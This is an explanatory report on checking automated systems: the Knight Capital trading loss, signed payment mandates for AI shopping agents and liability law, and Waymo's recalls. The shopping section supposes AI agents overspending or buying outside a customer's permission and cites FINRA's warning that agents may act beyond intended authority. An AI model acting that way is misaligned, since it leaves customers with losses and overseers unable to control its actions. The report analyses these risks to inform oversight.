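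Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations isn't evidence of either ability. A firm could also record what the approval request displayed and how long the person took to answer. If someone approved a forty-page attachment after two seconds, an auditor could reasonably conclude that they hadn't read it in that time, but a ten-minute delay wouldn't prove that they read it.

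## How are trades and payments made by machines checked, and who bears the loss?

For decades, brokers have let software send orders to stock exchanges without a person approving each one. The software may split one customer's order into many smaller ones within seconds, too fast for anyone to read them all first. Automatic limits therefore do most of the checking, and one failure where they were missing was very expensive.

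### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was running old code. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

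Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new SMARS code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

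Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold for each order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the eighth server received orders with the reused setting, it started Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was complete. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS.

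The server was supposed to carry out 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades for each order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its loss averaged around $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits, so people had to know them already. While trying to fix the problem, staff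 removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

A state check on any one of the trades would have passed, because Knight really had bought or sold the shares. Only a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have revealed the fault, and the SEC criticised Knight for not having a control that did this. It also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

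Knight bore the trading loss, and the SEC (2013) announced that the firm would also pay $12 million to settle the charges. Knight's orders made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. This affected other traders, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones.

### The market access rule

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised for breaking it.

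The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a credit or capital limit. The limits apply to each customer's total and to the broker's own total, so a customer can't avoid them by sending many small orders.

The broker also has to block orders with an unreasonable price or size, orders that look like duplicates, and orders from people it hasn't authorised. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. Knight had a control on prices, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because customers had sent them before the market opened.

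The financial limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the broker can't rely on limits supplied by a hedge fund that trades through it. The broker can hand some of the other regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but the first broker remains responsible for the whole system. The same separation makes a grant useful for an AI agent, because the agent doesn't decide how much it may do.

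Brokers have to review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive has to certify that the controls comply. Knight's case shows that such a certificate can be unreliable. Its chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC held was not equivalent to certifying that the controls complied. The wording was an accident, but the reviews behind it had a more serious flaw. Staff listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market by mistake. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders too.

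The rule therefore checks size, credit and authority, but not whether a trade is wise. If an agent orders shares in a company that is about to go bankrupt, at the market price and within its limit, the order should pass every control. Leaving out the wisdom of the trade is sensible, since a broker can calculate a customer's remaining credit in a fraction of a second but cannot know which shares will fall. However, it also makes years of compliant trading weak evidence of how good a trading program's judgment is.

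### How signed payment instructions work

A trading firm usually runs the program that makes its trades and loses its own money when the program fails. Shopping agents are more complicated because the customer, the agent's provider, the shop and the bank are normally different parties, and each may have a different account of what the customer wanted.

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to give the parties to an agent's purchase a common record. Version 0.2, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what method. It goes to the company that supplies the payment details, the merchant's payment processor and, if one is involved, the card network.

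If the customer is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant returns a signed list of the items, prices and terms. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, requires the merchant's signature. The customer then sees and approves the final order on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model.

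If the customer wants the agent to buy something later, the customer approves an "open" mandate with limits, such as the acceptable products and shops, because there is no final order yet for the merchant to sign. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits can include a price range, an overall budget and a list of permitted payees. The open mandate also names the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use the mandate. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final order with its private key and sends the order with the open mandate. The merchant checks the items against the limits, and the payment side checks the payment. If either finds a limit it doesn't recognise, it has to treat the check as failed.

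The card network sees only part of the transaction. The payment mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed order, which links the payment to a specific basket without revealing its contents. The merchant receives the list of permitted products but not necessarily the customer's price limit. This protects privacy, but an investigator has to combine the two sets of records after a dispute. AP2 describes how to check that they match but doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them or how a bank should obtain the merchant's records.

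The signed record is weaker evidence than it sounds, for two reasons. The agent writes the mandate that the customer approves, and AP2 lets the agent's provider sign for the customer if the merchant and the payment companies trust that provider. The sample mandate in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* is signed with a key labelled as the agent provider's. If the customer later says that the agent misunderstood the request, the main evidence against the customer may be a mandate that the agent wrote and its provider signed. Zhao's rule that a click in an agent's own chat window doesn't count as a grant seems to apply here, unless the trusted surface is independent of the agent.

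AP2 also relies on the agent not to use the same permission twice. After presenting a mandate, the agent must not present another for the same task until it receives a signed rejection. The rule for payments that time out is similar, because a missing reply doesn't prove that no payment was made. But AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a possible attacker, and a shop has no obvious way to know that the agent has already bought the same shoes from another shop.

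### What the card networks had launched by late 2026

Much of this was still unfinished in late 2026. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed a related system called Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning the two into common standards. The sample programs in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* use mock payment providers, so developers can try them without moving money.

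Mastercard released its Verifiable Intent specification for anyone to use, and *Verifiable Intent* says the specification should also work on other companies' payment networks. It too records what the customer authorised and shows each party only the part it needs. According to a FIDO Alliance page, no single participant sees the full record.

Products for shoppers had started to appear. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that Mastercard introduced a virtual card for agents on 17 September. Cardholders can cap the agent's spending, restrict where it shops or require approval before each purchase. Visa was still deploying its equivalent, Visa Intelligent Commerce, at that point.

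Visa and Mastercard both use tokens to control agents' purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026). A token stands in for the card number, so the agent can pay without having the real number, and the company that issues the token can restrict its use. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that the two networks are also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. This helps shops turn away impostors, but it doesn't prevent a genuine agent from buying the wrong thing.

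Few shoppers seem ready to let AI systems buy for them unsupervised. In a survey commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide and cited by Sataua, only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without their approval under conditions they had set. ACI sells payment software, but this result doesn't seem to serve its commercial interests.

### A pair of shoes for up to $120

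Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes in size 9 for no more than $120, and signs a mandate with that limit. In one case, the agent orders a pair for $180. In another, it pays $110 but the shoes are size 8.

The $180 order should fail before any money moves, because the payment side has to compare the amount with the signed limit. If the payment goes through anyway, the documents show a limit of $120 and a charge of $180. Nobody has to interpret the conversation or ask the agent to explain itself to establish that the purchase exceeded the customer's permission and that at least one company failed to make a check that AP2 requires.

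The $110 order is within the limit, so it passes the price check. Whether another check catches the mistake depends on how precisely the mandate identified the shoes. AP2 can restrict an order to a list of product codes. Its sample uses a shoe with a code ending in "womens_9_0", so a mandate like that would rule out a size 8. But the product title in the sample's open mandate is only "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", without a size. If the approval screen showed the title and not the code, a customer could sign for the wrong size without seeing it.

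The same complaint, "the agent bought the wrong size", can therefore describe quite different events.

| What happened | What the signed records show | Can they settle the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $180 | A limit of $120 and an order for $180 | Yes. The agent exceeded its permission. |
| The customer signed for size 9 only, and the agent ordered size 8 | Two different product codes | Yes. The merchant should have refused the order. |
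| The customer signed for the shoe in any size, and the agent ordered size 8 | An order that fits the mandate | No. The request for size 9 exists only in the conversation. |
| The agent put the code for size 8 in the mandate, and the customer signed it | An order that fits the mandate | No. The records count against the customer, who may still be right. |
| The agent ordered size 9, and the shop sent size 8 | A signed order for size 9 | Partly. They show what the shop promised, but not what was in the box. |

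The third and fourth rows are the hard cases because every check passes and only the customer knows that the result is wrong, as happened to the customer who wanted Tuesday's booking cancelled and lost Thursday's. A saved copy of the conversation would help, but the mandates don't include one. According to AP2's documentation, the agent should repeat back what it thinks the customer wants before an unattended purchase. This gives the customer a chance to spot the error, but only if the repeated version includes the detail that matters.

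Mastercard's system leaves more room for this dispute. *Verifiable Intent*, agent-intent's public description of the specification, lists the amount, payee and merchant as limits that software can enforce when the agent pays. The product's name, brand, colour and size only "provide informational context". An investigator could read these details afterwards, but a wrong size wouldn't by itself stop the payment.

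Some requests can't be reduced to codes. One of AP2's own examples is a request to buy two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Software can enforce the $1,000 limit, but two reasonable people could disagree about whether row 20 is close. AP2 lets the merchant require the customer's confirmation when a request doesn't point to a specific product, although this loses some of the convenience of having an agent that can buy while its owner is asleep.

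### Proof that the agent overspent may not bring the money back

The signed records can prove that the agent had no permission to spend $180, but that doesn't necessarily entitle the customer to a refund under US law.

Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits how much customers can lose to unauthorised transfers. The limit is $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss, and it rises if they wait longer. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it. But if the customer gave someone the card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are.

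Under the official commentary on the regulation, the customer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given. If someone lends a colleague a debit card to buy shoes for up to $120 and the colleague spends $180, the bank owes nothing, even if the limit was in writing. If an AI agent is in the same position as the colleague, a perfect record of the $120 limit would prove that the agent exceeded it, but the customer would still be liable.

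It isn't clear that an agent is in that position. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the customer initiated the transfer using a tool, so no other person was involved and the transfer can't have been unauthorised. The customer could reply that the agent's provider is an organisation and initiated it, but then the exception would apply, because the customer gave the provider access.

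The customer's better argument is probably based on the spending limit. A colleague who borrows a card can spend whatever is in the account, and the bank doesn't know about any private agreement to spend less. With a signed mandate or a restricted token, the customer has told the payment system in advance not to allow more than $120. That looks much like notifying the bank that a larger transfer isn't authorised. But the commentary discusses withdrawing a person's permission, not limiting it from the start, and the mandate may have gone to another company in the payment chain without the bank seeing it.

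The requirement that the customer received no benefit is another obstacle. Keeping the $180 shoes is a benefit, so the customer would at least have to return them. The case for a refund is stronger when a thief tricks the agent into making a transfer, because the customer gets nothing from the payment and the commentary treats access obtained through fraud or robbery as unauthorised. Even then, a bank might argue that the thief never had the customer's access details and only influenced an agent that did.

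Credit cards come under different rules, which limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for others to believe the use was permitted. A shop that receives a valid checkout mandate, and never sees the price limit in the payment mandate, has fairly good grounds for believing that the purchase was permitted.

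### What a chargeback can do

Many customers would start by asking their bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment under the card network's rules. The usual grounds include an unauthorised payment, goods that never arrived or were not as described, and a wrong amount. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence.

Signed mandates should make some of these disputes quicker to settle. For the $180 shoes, the bank could compare the charge with the limit. If the shop sent size 8 after signing an order for size 9, the customer could use the order to show that the goods were not as described. But if the agent ordered size 8 and the shop sent size 8, the shop did what it promised and can use the mandate as evidence against the customer.

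A buyer who receives the wrong shoes ordinarily returns them. The order in AP2's sample has a 30-day return policy, and consumers in the EU and the UK can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, though they may have to pay the postage. The buyer then loses a few dollars and some time over a wrong size. Buyers usually have no such right to cancel a ticket for a specific date, so an agent that buys the wrong concert ticket can leave its owner with the whole loss.

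The protocols don't specify who should pay for a wrong purchase. According to AP2's documentation, the protocol's evidence will help the payment networks decide whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the bank or another company is accountable. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible, the company referred back to Verifiable Intent, its record of the customer's instructions. Mastercard said that agents' purchases would carry the same protections as other card purchases, but didn't say who would ultimately pay if an agent bought something outside those instructions.

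According to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), a court in the United States can't order an AI agent to pay damages because software has no legal personality there. The loss has to fall on a user, developer, platform operator or some other person or company, but the analysis leaves open which of them should bear it.

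Businesses have less protection than consumers. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. Under the usual US law on bank transfers between companies, if a bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even from a payment it never authorised. An exception covers outsiders who got in without using anything the company controlled, but that does not describe a company's own agent working with the company's own credentials. This matters because PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes payments between businesses as where the card networks are working out their rules for agents.

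### Payments in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear the first €50 (£35 in the UK) if a card was lost or stolen, and the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

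The customer with the $180 shoes is probably better off under the European rules than in the United States. The European rules have no direct equivalent of the US commentary that makes customers fully liable when someone they trusted exceeds a limit. The bank's record that the card or app was used also isn't necessarily enough to prove authorisation. A signed mandate with a $120 limit would be good evidence that the customer never consented to $180. The bank would reply that the customer agreed to let the use of the agent's key count as consent, and the agent used its key.

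Under another rule, customers can ask within eight weeks for a refund of an authorised payment taken through the merchant if they didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. Parliament and the EU's legislators had in mind open-ended authorisations, such as hotel and car-hire charges, but an unattended purchase at one and a half times the signed limit fits the wording fairly well. Neither rule helps with the $110 shoes, because the customer agreed to a payment of that size and it was no larger than expected.

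For many online payments, European security rules require the customer's authentication to be linked to a specific amount and payee, so that a criminal can't alter either one afterwards. AP2's glossary calls this dynamic linking. A customer who signs "up to $120, from any of these shops" hasn't approved a specific amount or payee. Some payments are exempt, including some that merchants initiate under an earlier agreement, but banks and agent providers will have to show that an agent's purchase fits an exemption or ask the customer to come back and approve it.

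### What financial regulators have said about agents

FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, gave them the most specific warning about AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025. It warned that agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority their users intended, and that their many steps can be hard to trace afterwards. It suggested that firms monitor what agents can access, record what they do, restrict their behaviour and decide where a person should be involved. The report creates no new legal duties, but brokers are bound by the market access rule. The rule applies to an order from an AI agent just as it applied to the orders from SMARS, because it doesn't depend on how the sender reached the decision.

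In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and three other regulators discussed agents in DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). In it, the FCA says its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, already applies to financial firms that use agents. The paper adds that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". It recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person, and warns that an agent which compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost at once may be hard for its user to follow. The regulators describe the paper as a basis for discussion, not policy.

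The Consumer Duty applies to financial firms, and the company that provides a shopping agent may not be one. If a technology company's agent chooses size 8 and the bank pays exactly the amount in the mandate, the bank has a strong argument that it did its job. The customer's complaint is about the choice of shoes, which the bank did not check.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation E and its commentary, could provide the most useful clarification for American consumers. The commentary's examples of a relative and a co-worker were written for people who borrow a card. They don't settle whether an agent's provider counts as someone to whom the customer gave access, or whether a spending limit that the payment system received in advance changes the result. Answering the second question would decide who pays for the $180 shoes. For the $110 pair,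 the customer would still depend on the shop's returns desk and whatever the agent's provider promised in its terms.

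## How is a driverless car checked once it is on the road?

A driverless car moves too fast for anyone to approve its lane changes one by one, whereas a company can hold a payment overnight and a coding agent can wait while a programmer reads a command. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the fastest group of volunteers took a median of 16.3 seconds to approve or reject an action. A car at 65 miles an hour (about 29 metres a second) would travel more than 470 metres in that time.

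Regulators have to rely on evidence gathered before the software is released and on what the cars do afterwards. When the cars do something wrong, the company changes the software, and someone has to check whether the change worked. The fullest public record of this comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which operates in 15 US metro areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

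### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Neither requirement is numerical, so a lot depends on how the manufacturer argues its case and how hard the authorities question it.

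A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car stops for school buses. The safety case might divide this into smaller claims: the cameras recognise a school bus at dusk and in rain, the software treats an extended stop arm as an order to wait, and no other part of the software overrides that order. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an assessor can challenge any of them separately.

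The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises one of the proposals behind the rules. A simulator can repeat a rare event thousands of times, but the results are only as good as its model of the world, so the rules also set credibility criteria for virtual testing tools. On a track, engineers can test the real car with a child-sized dummy, but they can stage only a limited number of scenes. Road trials also expose the car to situations that nobody thought to stage.

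Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the product. Auditors look at how the company works, for example who has to check a new software release and what happens to a report of a near miss. Knight Capital would probably have failed such an audit. After release, the manufacturer has to monitor the cars' performance and report on it, and the cars have to store safety data that the authorities can examine.

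The forum dealt with two texts because countries regulate cars differently. In Europe and Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in if it later finds a defect. The American text doesn't bind companies until the US government turns it into national rules. At a meeting in January 2026, the US representative said the government intended to publish the draft for public comment. China's representative described a national regulation based on the same draft, with more detailed provisions.

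### How many miles without a death?

Counting deaths looks like a simpler test, but it takes an enormous number of miles. By early estimates from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about 1.1 people died in 2025 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the number of death-free miles needed to show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse is:

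3 ÷ (1.1 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 270 million miles

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation in 2016, with a nearly identical death rate, and got 275 million.

Even a fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. A fleet with the same true death rate as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 270 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe about 74%. A single death raises the requirement to roughly 430 million miles, and two deaths to about 570 million. The national rate includes every death, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison has to count deaths in the driverless fleet's crashes the same way. For example, it has to include a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died.

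The calculation also assumes that the same software drives all the miles, but Waymo keeps updating it. One version reached most of its cars in mid-September 2025, and Waymo began replacing it about seven weeks later, on 5 November. Waymo has since grown to about 4,500 cars. If each drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would need about ten months to cover 270 million miles, and in seven weeks it would cover only about 45 million. Older miles are still relevant because most of the software stays the same between versions. But they can't rule out a fault introduced by the latest update, and an update did introduce one in autumn 2025.

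### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can show sooner whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Potter reports that, according to Waymo's latest figures, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury.

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and other Waymo researchers counted the cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel, grouping them by severity and by type, such as collisions with pedestrians or at junctions. They compared these with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raised the human injury figures to allow for crashes that people don't report to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians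 and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury, though the second figure has a wide margin of uncertainty because serious crashes are rare.

The strongest outside support comes from insurance claims. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Claims are a useful second measure because they depend on who was responsible and don't rely on police reports. Waymo staff co-wrote this study too, so it is only partly independent.

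These percentages have several limitations. The human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beating that average is worthwhile, but the standard in the UN rules is a competent driver, who crashes less than the average one. The 2025 paper compared driving on ordinary streets, so its results are weak evidence about freeways, where Waymo later had its worst trouble. The adjustment for unreported crashes is based on an estimate. A smaller estimate would shrink Waymo's advantage, but the current one would have to be far too high for the advantage to disappear.

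Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects more broadly to relying on averages. In his 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, he argues that a fleet could injure fewer people overall and still be unacceptable if it moved risk onto a vulnerable group or drove in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. The behaviour of Waymo's cars around school buses is close to what he describes.

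### A fix for passing school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo described the cause in the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. This version sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, so the car moved off. The feature had not caused this problem before the update. Knight's Power Peg had also become dangerous after programmers changed something elsewhere in the code.

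Through its own monitoring, Waymo found the first known case, on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Its engineers traced the fault in October. After "successful validation" (the form's phrase), Waymo installed a correction on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Nobody had to bring a car to a garage, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated the software.

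Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, and that the district counted five more incidents after that. Some of the cars involved may not have had the updates yet, because installation continued until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

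The incidents continued into the new year. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents that happened in Austin on 12 and 14 January, about two months after the last car received the update.

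On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to investigate whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the recall fix. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses. It also said it had received no school-bus citations since March, a statement that St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) also reports.

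These two statements are compatible, and neither shows whether the correction worked. Waymo's cars drove with the known fault for about eight weeks before the company finished correcting it, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 25 in the following year, most would have come after the correction, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 80%. NHTSA's finding therefore shows that the cars kept passing buses, but not that the correction had no effect.

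If Waymo's claim is accurate, it is fairly good evidence of a later improvement. In November 2025, the Austin district was counting about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, there would have been about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November 2026. But a citation is issued only if somebody records the violation, so a lack of citations could also mean that enforcement changed or that Waymo's cars were avoiding the buses' routes.

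To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know how often the cars under each version of the software met a stopped school bus, and how often they passed it. Waymo presumably has most of this information, but the public doesn't. Bot Mutiny (2026), in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, reports that the agency's document marks even the total number of incidents as confidential.

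For an ordinary recall, such as one for a faulty airbag, counting the replaced parts is a reasonable way to measure progress. Waymo could truthfully report that every car had the new software, but that was a state check on the installation, and the recall was about how the cars behaved. The agents in *Incident-Arena* had the same problem when their repairs were in place but the service still failed.

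### Construction zones and the freeway ban

The next fault led to two recalls within six months. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, where the cars drove past signs saying a ramp was closed. The other seven happened on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars drove between cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

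After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures. That evidently didn't prevent the incidents in California a month later, so it restricted freeway driving again. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

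*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars drove into closed lanes again in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce how often the cars encountered closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Rivers and to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

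California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering places where people were working. He cited three cars that had driven into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter reports that an officer had to swerve in front of that car to slow it down.

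Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways throughout the country, although the order applied only in California. It told reporters that the Burlingame incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". They are hard to see as isolated after 13 similar entries in the spring, a recall meant to prevent more, and at least eight in the autumn. The lack of injuries matters in judging how much harm the fault had done, but a construction worker would reasonably care more about whether it would happen again.

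On 19 November, Waymo filed two further recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one covers closed freeway lanes and that the company was still developing a remedy. In the meantime, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall covers junctions where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

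News reports give different totals because they refer to different recalls. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Rivers gives 4,488 for each of the November recalls, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The table also includes an earlier recall over flooded roads, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
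| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, installed by 17 November 2025. NHTSA is now examining whether it was adequate. |
| May 2026 | On faster roads, slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | 3,791 | An interim measure on every affected car at the time of filing |
| June 2026 | Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, installed by 29 June. Cars entered closed lanes again from October. |
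| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | In development, with freeway service suspended |
| November 2026 | Failing to respond properly to people directing traffic | 4,488 | Software update, completed on 6 November |

Waymo describes such recalls as a normal part of testing and improving its technology. This view has some merit, because Waymo found the first school-bus incident itself and can change the behaviour of every car it owns within two weeks, which no authority can do with human drivers. But twice it installed a correction across its whole fleet and the same kind of incident happened again. Its validation before release, whatever that involved, did not predict how the cars would behave on the road.

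The DMV requires Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to California's freeways. Waymo could first replay the recorded incidents in a simulator with the new software, then drive past real closures with a trained person at the wheel. Even passing 300 closures without a mistake would only support a failure rate below about 1%, which might still be too high for a fleet of thousands.

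### Few crashes, but a broken rule

Waymo announced the school-bus recall and defended its safety record in the same statement. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers, but that it should still do better around school buses. A company's cars can have few injury crashes and still pass stopped school buses illegally, because an illegal pass rarely leads to a collision.

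Suppose a car that illegally passes a school bus has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child. A fleet could do this 100 times and still have about a 99% chance of hitting nobody (0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). In that case, its crash statistics would look the same as if it had stopped every time. The rule against passing exists because the rare collision can kill a child, so waiting for a collision to appear in the statistics would defeat the rule's purpose.

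US crash reporting also misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but the rule doesn't cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA's first school-bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), began with media reports. NHTSA opened a separate investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), after the company reported a crash in Santa Monica that injured a child. To catch dangerous behaviour before it causes a crash, regulators also need reports of broken rules and near misses, which is one attraction of the UN requirement to monitor cars in service.

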